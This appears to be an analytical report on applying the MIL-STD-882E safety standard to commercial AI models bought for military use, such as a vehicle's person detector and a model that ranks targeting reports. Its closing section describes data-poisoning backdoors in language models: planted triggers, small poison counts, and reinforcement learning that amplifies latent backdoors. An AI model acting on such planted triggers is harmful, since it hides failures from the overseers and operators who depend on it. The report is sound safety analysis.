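Section 4's general duty to pass safety requirements down to vendors applies whether or not the contract names any task. Task 101.2.4 makes this duty more concrete by requiring the contractor to define the hazard analyses, risk assessment inputs and verification data that its vendors will produce, including format and method.

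In Example A, the main contractor could use this task to ask the detector company for a table of test results for darkness, rain, people lying down and people half hidden by vegetation. For each condition, the table would show how many people appeared in the test images and how many the detector missed. The contractor could also fix the test procedure in advance so that the company can't choose an easy one. Without the task, the contractor might argue that a general safety paragraph in the license satisfies Section 4.

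Even when the contract includes the task, the duty falls on the contractor. The detector company has to do the work only if it signs a subcontract that requires it. If the contractor bought the detector under standard online terms, it has promised the Army evidence that it cannot require the detector company to produce. The contractor will then have to test the detector itself or admit that the evidence is missing, and the Army should find out which before it awards the contract.

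Section 4.3.1.d gives the government "government purpose rights" in everything recorded in the hazard tracking system it shares with the contractor. The same rights cover studies, analyses, test data and notes generated under the contract in connection with the tracking system. Task 101.2.6 requires the tracking system to include vendors' hazard data too.

Under the Part 27 definition, government purpose rights allow the government to use data internally without restriction and to release it to outsiders for government purposes, including competitive procurement. If an AI company records its detector's weaknesses in detail, a rival bidding for the next vehicle could read that record. The company's lawyers may therefore keep the entries short.

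Tests that the vendor ran before the contract were not generated under it, so the clause gives the government no rights in them unless someone records them in the tracking system. The standard also states that it does not supersede laws and regulations, so a vendor can reasonably argue that the commercial license policy prevails where it conflicts with the standard. The parties can compromise by recording the finding in the tracking system and keeping the vendor's underlying files under a separate nondisclosure agreement. The Army could then act on the finding but might be unable to show a later contractor the evidence behind it.

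### What the released AI agreements contain

The agreements that The Intercept obtained in 2026 are the best public evidence of what the department has negotiated. They total more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That purpose is broad enough to include both a scheduling assistant and the targeting model in Example B.

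The clearest language on testing is in the disputed OpenAI document, which makes testing the company's Mission Models a deliverable. The Intercept found no description of the security problems that the tests would cover. The February 2026 version kept the testing heading, so the final agreement probably included some kind of testing. A safety engineer would need to know which failures the tests looked for, how many failures were unacceptable, and whether the results go to the programs that use the model, but none of this is in the public pages.

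The documentation terms are more promising. All four agreements provide for two-way data sharing, and the released papers also provide for briefings on model performance and risk forecasts from vendors. A briefing is useful, but it doesn't replace a test report that an engineer can check and keep.

The February amendment seems to give the military generous access to OpenAI's engineers, who work inside the military to help staff use the system and can deploy to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer sitting beside the targeting staff in Example B might well be able to explain why a report ended up 140th, but this access doesn't settle whether the engineer may disclose how the company trained the model. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, but the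 government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that they agreed to no such terms.

The Intercept concluded that the OpenAI agreement ultimately allows any use that the government considers legal, but OpenAI told the outlet that the signed agreement excludes mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. In Example B, the model ranks reports and officers choose the targets. The department could therefore say that no automated decision takes place and that the last exclusion does not apply, even if the officers never see a report ranked below thirtieth.

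OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it retains "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the safeguards around its models, and that it deploys those models only through the cloud. This may well prevent misuse, but it also leaves the company in charge of filters that can change what a targeting staff sees. A program would want the contract to require notice of changes to those filters.

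Outsiders know even less about the May 2026 agreements with eight companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to the department that it had announced them with "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" (Warren, 2026). The earlier awards had drawn similar criticism. DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon's AI office was not fully open about whether it had vetted the four models beforehand. Heidy Khlaaf argued in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment normally take far longer than these awards allowed. As a safety engineer, she is making an informed judgment, but the department may have done testing that it didn't disclose.

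### Security reports and safety evidence

Congress has begun to legislate on military AI, mostly with security in mind. Security reports cover theft, tampering or misuse, while safety evidence has to show how often a model fails, and under what conditions, when nobody is attacking it. In Example A, a security report would cover theft of the detector's weights, which doesn't affect the vehicle's braking, but it would not cover the detector missing soldiers in ponchos.

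| Measure | Status | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Law since December 18, 2025 | The Secretary of Defense |
| AI incident reporting program | House subcommittee draft, May 2026 | The department; contractors' duties unclear |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed in the Senate, October 2026 | Companies with AI deals of $100 million or more |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and "associated governance". The policy must address threats such as tampered models, data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but their stated aim is resistance to "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The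 section also required a report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The section puts no duty on vendors, but the department could use the policy to decide what to require of them.

The House proposal comes closest to addressing safety. It would create a central program for reporting and tracking AI incidents, including those in which a system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or its performance materially degrades. A near miss between the vehicle and a soldier would qualify. Contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures, but *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), another Wiley alert, found it unclear who would have to report. Wiley also warned that broad reporting might make companies hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. That would hurt programs, which need early access while they can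 still change their designs.

As Vincent describes it, the Senate bill would give the secretary 180 days to issue regulations. Covered companies would then have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days.

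The seven-day period would start when the company discovers that an issue is material, which may be long after it discovers the issue. The regulations would also have to specify whether the $100 million threshold applies to an agreement's ceiling or its recorded value, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement is above the threshold by its ceiling and far below it by its recorded value.

Some of these reports could still alert a safety engineer to a hazard. If a vendor disclosed that its language model sometimes drops items from long lists, the targeting staff in Example B would want to know right away. But the reports would go to the Pentagon's leadership, and the staff's program office would benefit only if someone there passed them on. Even then, the office would learn that a failure had happened but not how often to expect it.

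### Bargaining power

The size of the buyer affects what a vendor will agree to. A small program that buys a detector through a main contractor may represent a tiny fraction of the AI company's sales, so the company can refuse Task 101 and lose almost nothing. The contractor also has a schedule to keep, and may choose a vendor that accepts no safety duties over one that wants three months to negotiate them.

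The department has much more to offer, including access to classified networks and a workforce of millions, but it doesn't simply dictate terms. If OpenAI's account is right, the company got the department to drop the clause on "minimal refusal rates". The department's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses ended in a rupture. The department can bring in other suppliers, as it did in May 2026, but if they all offer similarly thin evidence, competition won't improve it unless the department makes better evidence a condition of the award.

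A small program does have the advantage of knowing exactly what it needs. The Army team in Example A can name the conditions in which a missed person would be killed, and it can look for a specialized vision company that would value a defense customer enough to test its model in those conditions. It can also score offers partly on the evidence vendors submit with them. A department-wide agreement has to serve accountants, translators and targeting staffs, so its terms are unlikely to require a vendor to state how often its model omits a report about civilians.

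In the targeting staff's case, another office signed that agreement, so the program has no contract with the vendor through which to pass down Task 101. The program can ask that office to add a deliverable, such as omission rates on realistic sets of reports, before the staff begins to rely on the model. If the office declines, the program can still assign safety tasks to the contractor that builds the filter, the standing instructions and the screen, and have that contractor test the vendor's model from the outside.

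## How much analysis the safety standard demands of purchased software

MIL-STD-882E bases the required depth of software analysis on the severity of the worst possible mishap and the software's control over it. Testing a vendor's model from the outside is enough only when the possible harm is modest or the software has little influence over it. For more serious functions, section 4.4 also requires the acquisition program to analyze the software's internals, even if the software was purchased.

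### Software control categories

The Department of Defense sorts software functions into five control categories:

- **Category 1 (autonomous):** The software controls hardware that could hurt someone, and nothing else can detect an error and step in before the mishap.
- **Category 2 (semi-autonomous):** The software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. The category also covers displays that call for an immediate, predetermined action by an operator, if a software failure would allow the mishap.
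- **Category 3 (redundant fault tolerant):** The software issues commands that a separate "control entity" must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, the system has redundant, independent protections for each hazardous condition.
- **Category 4 (influential):** The software produces information that helps an operator decide, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
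- **Category 5 (no safety impact):** The software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

The program assigns a category to a function in its setting, not to a product, so the same detector could be in category 1 on a vehicle and category 5 in an application that sorts holiday photographs. The control entity in category 3 can be software logic or firmware as well as a person, according to the glossary in the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide that turns the standard's general requirements into specific tasks.

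### The criticality index and its tasks

The control category and the severity of the mishap together give the software criticality index (SwCI), a number from 1 to 5:

| Severity | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

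This looks like the risk matrix but measures something else. A low index means that the program has more work to do, not that the software is unacceptable. The index sets the level of rigor:

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Contribution to risk if tasks are unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| SwCI 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
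| SwCI 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| SwCI 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| SwCI 5 | None | None | None |

The last column comes from the standard's Table VI. If the program skips a required task or never specifies it, it must record the software's contribution to system risk at the level shown. The program manager must then document whether the program will pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk. Good test results don't change the rating. If the detector in Example A is SwCI 1 and nobody has analyzed its code, its contribution is High even after 50,000 trials without a collision.

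The standard describes the tasks at each index in only one sentence. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E defines little analysis that scales with risk, and suggests borrowing from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The Joint Services guide provides the missing detail in a table, which marks 26 tasks as required at level 4, 37 at level 3, 48 at level 2 and 53 at level 1, in addition to the hazard analyses that every program must do.

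Level 1 adds only five tasks to those required at level 2, but they are the ones least suited to neural networks. The developer must walk through the safety-critical code, inspect it for faults, trace every path through the safety functions, and confirm that each variable and statement has a predefined behavior. The fifth task, discussed below, is a demanding form of test coverage.

### Example A

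The severity is Catastrophic, and the control category depends on the rest of the vehicle:

| Category | A design that would fit | Index | If tasks are unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detector alone decides when to brake | SwCI 1 | High |
| 2 | A separate radar can also stop the vehicle in time | SwCI 1 | High |
| 3 | The vehicle moves only while an independent controller confirms that the path is clear, with redundant sensors for each hazardous condition | SwCI 2 | Serious |
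| 4 | The detector draws boxes on the screen of a remote driver, who watches the whole track anyway | SwCI 3 | Medium |

Adding the radar moves the detector from category 1 to category 2 but leaves the index at SwCI 1. The radar makes the vehicle safer, and the risk matrix will reflect that, but the program must still do the same analysis of the detector. A lower top speed would reduce that analysis only if a collision could no longer kill anyone, which is hard to argue for a loaded truck.

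The last row is open to challenge, because category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature" and the standard reserves "safety-related" for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. On a strict reading, information that could lead to a death is safety-critical and can't be in category 4, although the matrix has a cell for category 4 software with Catastrophic severity. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) follows the strict reading. It treats category 3 as the safest category available to software that could cause a catastrophe by controlling hardware or supplying safety-critical information. Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote as Navy engineers but not on the Navy's behalf. If they are right, SwCI 2 is the least demanding index the detector can be assigned.

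Under the Joint Services guide, engineers who put numbers in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause a mishap, should also set the probability of software failure to one. Suppose somebody stands in the vehicle's path 100 times during its service life. The detector is assumed to miss the person every time. If the radar misses one person in 1,000, the chance of at least one collision is about 9.5 percent. That is Probable under the standard's sample figures, which makes the risk High. A second sensor with the same miss rate as the radar would cut the chance to about one in 10,000, which is Remote and makes the risk Serious. This assumes that the two sensors fail independently, which they may not do in thick dust.

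The fault tree shows how much the design depends on the detector, but the program must still analyze the detector. The hazard record could therefore show a Serious collision risk next to a High software contribution, and the standard has no formula for combining the two. Since Table VI calls for acceptance "of a HIGH risk", the program can't use the Serious rating to avoid the acceptance decision.

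### Example B

The severity is again Catastrophic, but the category depends on how the officers work.

If they use the model's ranking as a convenience and read all several hundred reports before recommending a target, they will still see the report about families moving into a building, even if it is ranked 140th. The model is then in category 4, at least if one accepts that category for lethal hazards, and the index is SwCI 3. The program must analyze requirements and architecture and run in-depth tests.

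Now suppose they have time for only thirty reports. Category 4 no longer fits, because avoiding the mishap depends on an officer noticing something that isn't on the screen. Category 3 would fit if the system had several independent protections, such as a second analyst who reads everything and a separate check on who is in the building. Without them, the closest match is category 2, because a failure in what the screen displays would allow the mishap. That makes the index SwCI 1, which requires all four kinds of analysis.

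The model doesn't fit category 2 exactly, because the category's wording describes something like an alarm, which prompts an operator to take a known action, and a missing report gives the operator nothing to act on. An engineer might argue for category 1 instead, but that category requires control over hardware, which the model doesn't have. The choice makes no practical difference when the severity is Catastrophic, because both categories then give SwCI 1.

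The same model, with the same instructions and screen, can therefore go from SwCI 3 to SwCI 1 because the staff gets busier. It makes sense to classify it for the busiest day the program expects. Otherwise, the program will have done too little analysis for the conditions in which officers depend on the model most.

### Models known only through queries

Testing alone is enough only at SwCI 4, and no function in the Catastrophic row of the matrix has that level. Any function that could kill someone therefore requires at least an analysis of requirements and architecture, unless it belongs in software control category 5. Calling a model "only advisory" doesn't place it in that category, which excludes software that provides safety-significant information.

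A program that can only query a model can test it but can't examine its architecture, so it seems to leave a required task undone for every lethal function in categories 1 to 4. Under Table VI, the program would record the model's contribution to risk as Medium at SwCI 3, Serious at SwCI 2 and High at SwCI 1. If the officers in Example B read only thirty reports, the hosted model's contribution would be High no matter how well it did in tests.

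Under Table VI, the program can still use such a model if somebody accepts the risk created by the missing analysis. The table also gives the program manager the option of getting the analysis by spending "the resources required". But with a hosted model, no amount of money will give the program access to the architecture unless the vendor agrees to show it, so the manager's only real option may be to have the risk accepted.

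A program could resist this conclusion by arguing that "architecture" refers to the system around the model, or that the standard lets it tailor the tasks.

### Architecture as the surrounding system

The standard does not define "architecture", and its software tables deal with functions. In Example A, the function is stopping for a person, which involves the camera, the code that resizes the image, the detector, the confidence threshold and the brake logic. An engineer can analyze this architecture while treating the detector as a single box, by diagramming the parts, asking what happens if the detector's output is wrong or late, and finding out what else would stop the vehicle.

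The standard offers some support for this reading. Its non-mandatory Appendix B lists "input/output testing and verification" of non-developmental items among possible test tasks, so programs were evidently expected to judge some purchased software by its inputs and outputs. Few vendors hand over their designs, so programs could hardly use commercial software otherwise.

The appendix lists input/output testing as a kind of test, not as a replacement for analysis. The detector also counts as software under the standard, so the program's analysis has to cover it. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require developers to trace every safety requirement to both the system architecture and the software architecture. They also warn that systems with many commercial components are especially likely to contain hidden or undocumented functions, which a block diagram wouldn't reveal.

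The argument is reasonable at SwCI 3, where architecture is the deepest analysis required. A program that has thoroughly analyzed everything around the model could defend calling the task complete, provided it also records what it doesn't know about the model. At SwCI 2, the argument would also require "design" to mean only the design of the surrounding parts. At SwCI 1, it would require "code" to exclude the code of the component most likely to cause the accident. That can't be right, because the standard defines level of rigor as the work needed for "a sufficient level of confidence" that the function will perform as required.

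### Tailoring the tasks

A program can change the standard's tables or the list of tasks used to carry them out, and the two changes need different approvals. Changing the control categories, the matrix or Table VI requires formal approval under the policy of the program's military department or agency. Under Appendix B, a tailored matrix should still meet or exceed the original level-of-rigor tasks. Because the wording is "should" rather than "shall", an approving official could perhaps accept less, but a matrix that required less analysis of opaque models would go against the standard's guidance.

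The detailed task list is easier to change. The Joint Services guide allows changes if both the buyer and the developer approve them, and it requires a written justification. It also recommends getting agreement from the outside safety authorities who will later review the system. For example, a rushed program with unusually many safety requirements might formally review only the safety-critical ones. The guide says that budgets and schedules may influence such choices, but that this will probably leave more safety risk.

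The guide recommends that programs change which levels a task applies to rather than its wording. This is poor advice for neural networks, because the wording often doesn't fit them. A sensible program would replace a test of every code branch with a test of the conditions that matter on the track. Five distances, four kinds of light, four postures and three kinds of clothing make 240 combinations, each of which the Army could stage many times. This would reveal far more about when the detector fails than the original task would, though it wouldn't explain why.

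Tailoring is legitimate when it replaces an unsuitable method with one that serves the same purpose. Dropping architecture analysis because the vendor won't cooperate is much harder to justify. The program would know no more about the model, but its records would no longer show a gap. Appendix B advises programs to assess insufficient evidence as risk, so a tailored task list that yields too little evidence should lead to the same result as Table VI.

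### What each analysis could mean for a model

Nagy and Sivapragasam leave open what architecture, design or code analysis means for a neural network when even its developer has limited understanding of how it works. The answer depends on the kind of analysis and on whether the model is open-weight or hosted.

**Requirements.** The program can do this analysis for both examples. It writes the requirements itself, links each one to a hazard and decides how to verify it. For Example A, one requirement might be that the detector finds a person lying beside the track from 30 meters away, in rain, with a stated maximum miss rate. For Example B, one might be that any report of civilians in a proposed target appears on the first screen. Neither vendor built its model to these requirements, so the analysis shows what the program needs but not whether the purchased model provides it. The analysis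 can still expose a bad idea early. If nobody on the targeting staff can define an "important" report precisely enough to test, the program shouldn't use a model to rank reports by importance.

The program can usually see an open-weight model's architecture, including how many layers the network has, how they connect and what size of image it accepts. These details can reveal hazards even if the program knows nothing about the training data. Suppose the camera has an ordinary lens with a 90-degree view, and the program shrinks each image to 640 pixels across. A person half a meter wide at 30 meters takes up only about five pixels. If the vehicle needs 30 meters to stop, the engineer has found a serious problem before testing.

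With a hosted model, the program may learn only part of this. Vendors commonly state how much text a model accepts at once, so an engineer can work out whether several hundred reports will fit. But the vendor may not disclose whether a filter removes material before it reaches the model, or whether different requests go to different models. The program could complete the analysis of its own side of the connection but would have to list the rest as missing.

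At levels 1 and 2, the guide requires developers to separate safety-critical functions from less critical ones. If they don't, retesting after a change has to cover the less critical functions with the same rigor. A language model may use the same weights to translate, draft emails and rank intelligence reports, so the buyer can't separate the ranking function from the others, even with access to the weights.

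**Design.** A program using an open-weight model can study how the detector turns the network's raw output into decisions. Many detectors discard one of two heavily overlapping boxes on the assumption that both show the same object. When two soldiers walk close together, the detector may report only one, possibly the farther one. An engineer can find this behavior by reading the published code, and can change it. The design also includes the vendor's choice of training examples, which the program usually can't see.

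A program with a hosted model can review its own instructions, its filter and the layout of its screen. The guide requires a safety review of the user interface at levels 1 and 2, and reviewers might well question why the screen stops at thirty reports. The program can repeat queries to check whether the same reports always get the same ranking. If the ranking varies, the program can't trace the cause. It can also measure delays, but it can't examine how the vendor's servers behave when many customers use them at once.

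Engineers can read the program that runs an open-weight image detector. They may find ordinary mistakes, such as swapped color channels or a crash on a damaged image. But most of the detector's behavior comes from its weights, and an individual weight has no predefined behavior to check.

The guide's hardest coverage task is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "brake if the vehicle is moving and a person is ahead", the tester varies one condition at a time. A neural network has few such rules. It performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty road may exercise almost all of its code. Tests could therefore achieve excellent coverage even if the network had never learned to recognize soldiers in ponchos.

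A program can't test every possible input instead. A 640 by 640 pixel color image contains about 1.2 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has almost three million digits. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a program probably can't perform the full set of tasks for a machine learning function that could lead to a catastrophe. Their argument applies even to models that a program trains itself, so open weights don't solve the problem. With a hosted model, the program can't do even the ordinary code review, so the vendor would have to do it and share the results.

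An open-weight model therefore has a clear advantage at SwCI 3, where the program can do all the required analysis itself, and a partial one at SwCI 2. At SwCI 1, a program that has the model's weights can mark more of the required tasks complete than one using a hosted model, but reviewing the code reveals little about what the network learned. A program that strictly applied the definition of level of rigor would record the code analysis of either model as incomplete.

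### Navy and Army proposals

Nagy and Sivapragasam tested the existing method on an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. They found that engineers can identify severity, control category and SwCI in the usual way whether or not the function uses machine learning, but that problems begin with the tasks that follow. Their main remedy is to give the software less control, aiming for category 3.

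They would also add three columns to the standard hazard worksheet. The first scores whether a function is an "AI type". A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they trained it on a sample of the cases it will handle. Either point triggers extra scrutiny. The detector in Example A gets at least one, because its training images don't include every person it might have to detect. The program uses the second column to explain why conventional software wouldn't suffice, and the third to explain why the function must be autonomous.

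The advice is sound, but it doesn't solve a program's problem, because category 3 with a Catastrophic severity still gives SwCI 2, which requires design analysis. The paper also acknowledges that category 3 is harder to reach with AI, because the AI is often the only part of the system that reviews the data. The targeting staff with time for thirty reports are in this situation.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command is considering deeper changes than the Navy engineers, who would keep the categories and worry about the tasks. Its safety office would revisit both. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing by Mutuel from that office, lists the criteria for software control, the choice of level of rigor and the assessment of software's contribution to risk as items to adapt for AI. The office had begun to update its software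 safety regulation accordingly, and its list of topics also included non-developmental items.

Example B supports the Army's approach, since a missing report doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. Mutuel recommends system theoretic process analysis, which starts from losses and unsafe actions instead of broken parts. An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For the targeting staff, the unsafe action is recommending a building while families are inside. The analyst then works backward to everything that could lead an officer to make that recommendation, including an accurate summary that omits the families. This can uncover a hazard even when no component has failed in the ordinary sense.

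The briefing also ranks AI by its role, from assisting a person to making decisions that nobody can override. Example B would sit near the bottom of that scale because it helps a person decide, yet it can reach SwCI 1. The scale describes who makes the decision, but the control category also depends on whether anything would catch a mistake, so a program can't substitute one for the other.

Mutuel calls system-theoretic analysis "not a complete solution", and the briefing doesn't specify which tasks would replace code or design analysis for a purchased model. An Army program that wants substitutes must propose them itself, defend each one to the people who approve its task list, and record any work left undone under Table VI.

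## What stays unknown when training cannot be inspected

An entry under Table VI records that a program left some analysis of a model undone. The official who accepts the resulting risk also needs to know what that analysis might have found. If the vendor keeps the model's training private, the program can't tell whether the training data covered military conditions, included the data the program later uses for testing, or contained planted or harmful material. It also can't tell whether the training process itself went wrong.

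These gaps matter because training data serves much of the purpose that written requirements serve for ordinary software. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that it provides the "underlying specifications" that shape an AI system's behavior and risks. They suggest that military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

A vendor could disclose the weights, the training data, or the training records, meaning the code, settings, logs and saved intermediate versions of the model. Each would help with different questions:

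| Unknown | Weights | Training data | Training records | Can testing stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did training cover military conditions? | No | Largely | Partly | Yes, for conditions the program tests |
| Did training include the test data? | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Yes, with new, unpublished test data |
| Did the data contain planted or harmful material? | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Poorly for planted triggers, better for ordinary bias |
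| Did the training process go wrong? | Rarely | No | Often | Partly |

### Military conditions

If the vendor trained the detector in Example A on street photographs, the detector may miss soldiers who lie down, wear camouflage or stand behind branches. A second detector trained on similar photographs may well miss the same soldiers.

Published tests cover military vehicles more than soldiers, but they show how hard it is to predict a commercial model's performance. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts et al., 2025) tested nine pretrained models on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. Without further training, the models identified between 31 and 88.5 percent correctly. Two models of nearly the same size scored 55.6 and 81 percent. They differed in training data and method, among other things, so a buyer who knew only their size could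 not have predicted the gap.

The researchers, at the Dutch organization TNO, then covered parts of each picture with gray marks. Fine specks that imitated rain and snow lowered scores more than solid shapes did. With about 80 percent of the picture covered, the model that had scored 81 percent dropped 21.6 points with vertical bars and 60.2 points with simulated rain.

Fine-tuning helped much less in bad conditions than in good ones. When the team trained a new final layer for one model, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88 percent. Its average accuracy across all levels of artificial snow, calculated by multiplying the published accuracy and robustness scores, rose only from about 30 to 32 percent. A program that tested only on clear pictures might expect a similar 32-point gain in a snowstorm. The team ran each test only once, and the artificial snow was a crude imitation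 made of gray specks, so the difference between the two gains matters more than the exact figures.

Results on real footage were equally uneven. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 81 percent model on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of Ukraine. The model classified 81 percent correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third, a difference the team attributed to video quality. A program that had tested it on only the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on footage like the third.

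The thermal cameras used by the program in Example A add another difficulty. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tests detectors on the dataset they were trained on and on others. On one dataset, the false-detection rate was 0.030 when the detector had been trained on that dataset and 0.760 when it had been trained on different data. Even on familiar data, the detectors missed more than half of the drones at the chosen confidence threshold. A distant drone is harder to find than a nearby soldier, but the rise in false detections is a reason not to assume that one set of thermal images can represent another.

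The program couldn't determine from the weights what the training images contained. The images would show whether anyone in them wore a rain poncho, but not whether the model had learned to detect people in ponchos. The thermal researchers knew which dataset each detector had trained on and still couldn't fully explain the results. Detectors trained on grayscale images did poorly on a color-coded dataset, while detectors trained on the color-coded images did considerably better on other datasets. The researchers suspected that image format contributed to this imbalance, but couldn't separate its effect from differences in scenery and camera position.

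The detector, like other such models, also can't reliably flag inputs that are unlike its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold.

Testing is a good substitute for disclosure, provided the program tests the right conditions. If the Army stages 300 passes with a soldier lying beside the track in the rain, and the detector finds the soldier every time, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate in those conditions is about 1 percent. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) offers a design that a program could copy. It tests public detectors on newly recorded military images of people and vehicles, including small and partly hidden ones,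 both as downloaded and after fine-tuning on civilian aerial images. A program can run the same kind of test on hosted models. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), for example, puts the same questions about overhead images to open models and to closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Conditions that nobody thought to stage are a harder problem. Alblas and colleagues tried to find such conditions automatically by having other AI models group test images and describe what each group had in common. The method picked out defects that the team had added to photographs of dogs, but its descriptions of different groups of military images overlapped, and the team concluded that the method couldn't yet replace human review. Knowing what the vendor's training data lacked would help testers decide where to look.

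### Test data that the model has already seen

A test measures a model's ability on new cases only if the model hasn't trained on the test data. Suppose two vendors report results on the same public set of pedestrian photographs. One detector finds 97 percent of the people and the other finds 92 percent, so the program in Example A buys the first. If that detector trained on those photographs, its score partly measures memory, and the other detector might have been safer on the track.

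The targeting staff in Example B could make a similar mistake while trying to make their test realistic. Suppose they test the model on the reports from before a real strike that killed civilians, and it ranks the report about families near the top. If journalists later investigated the strike, the model may have trained on their articles, which named the building. It could do much worse with a building that nobody has written about.

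Researchers often can't rule out that a model was trained on their test data. Alblas and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used may have been trained on the public vehicle pictures and even the Ukraine videos, so the scores of 81 and 88 percent could be too high. Vendors have the same problem with their own tests. Anthropic (2025) included a section on contaminated evaluation data in a pilot report on the risks of its models.

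Earlier exposure to data from the same source as a test can make a large difference to a model's results. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) compares models that recognize objects in radar images. It reports that when labeled examples were scarce, the only model whose pretraining included such data led the next best by well over 20 percent.

That lead isn't necessarily false. If a program's radar produces images like those in the test, the earlier exposure makes the model better at its actual job, but if the radar is different, the score is too optimistic. The researchers could interpret the lead because they knew what each model had trained on, whereas a buyer of a closed model would see only the score.

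If the program had the training data, it could search that data for its test images and for near-copies, such as neighboring frames from the same video. A record of which datasets the vendor used might be enough to check for overlap. With only the weights, engineers can get at most indirect evidence. They can sometimes infer from a model's responses that a particular item was in its training data.

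New test data makes disclosure largely unnecessary. One of the TNO datasets contains 1,813 images of objects from 80 unpublished videos recorded in France and Norway, so the models could not have been trained on it. A program can record similar data on its own track. But testing a hosted model sends the test data to the vendor. If the vendor keeps the queries and trains its next model on them, the program can't use them to judge that model. The contract should forbid this, and the staff in Example B would be wise to write some new reports for each version anyway.

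### Planted and harmful material

The model in Example B might rank reports sensibly in every test, yet push any report containing a certain rare phrase to the bottom. Engineers call this kind of planted response to a trigger a backdoor. An attacker can create one through data poisoning, which means getting malicious documents into the training data, for instance by putting them on public web pages that vendors collect.

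Poisoning a model may take very few documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The work involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

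Poisoning the training data with 100 documents didn't work, but 250 documents worked at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the leading commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a commercial model hide reports about civilians. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor.

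*AI模型越大越容易被投毒？*, a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes a later study of a more dangerous behavior by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic. The team poisoned 0.1 percent of the early training text for models of up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. With the trigger present, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts. Without the trigger, the recorded rate was 0.0 percent, so ordinary tests would have found nothing. The rate with the trigger could be as low as about 8 percent on a single attempt.

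Later training can even strengthen a planted behavior. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, started with language models in which a planted behavior appeared at most 0.2 percent of the time. Zhang then trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training reinforces whatever scores well. The behavior rose to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on new ones. Nobody had tampered with this second stage. The behavior spread because it earned higher scores. A program that trained an inherited language model further, in good faith, could also strengthen a behavior that had barely appeared in its acceptance tests.

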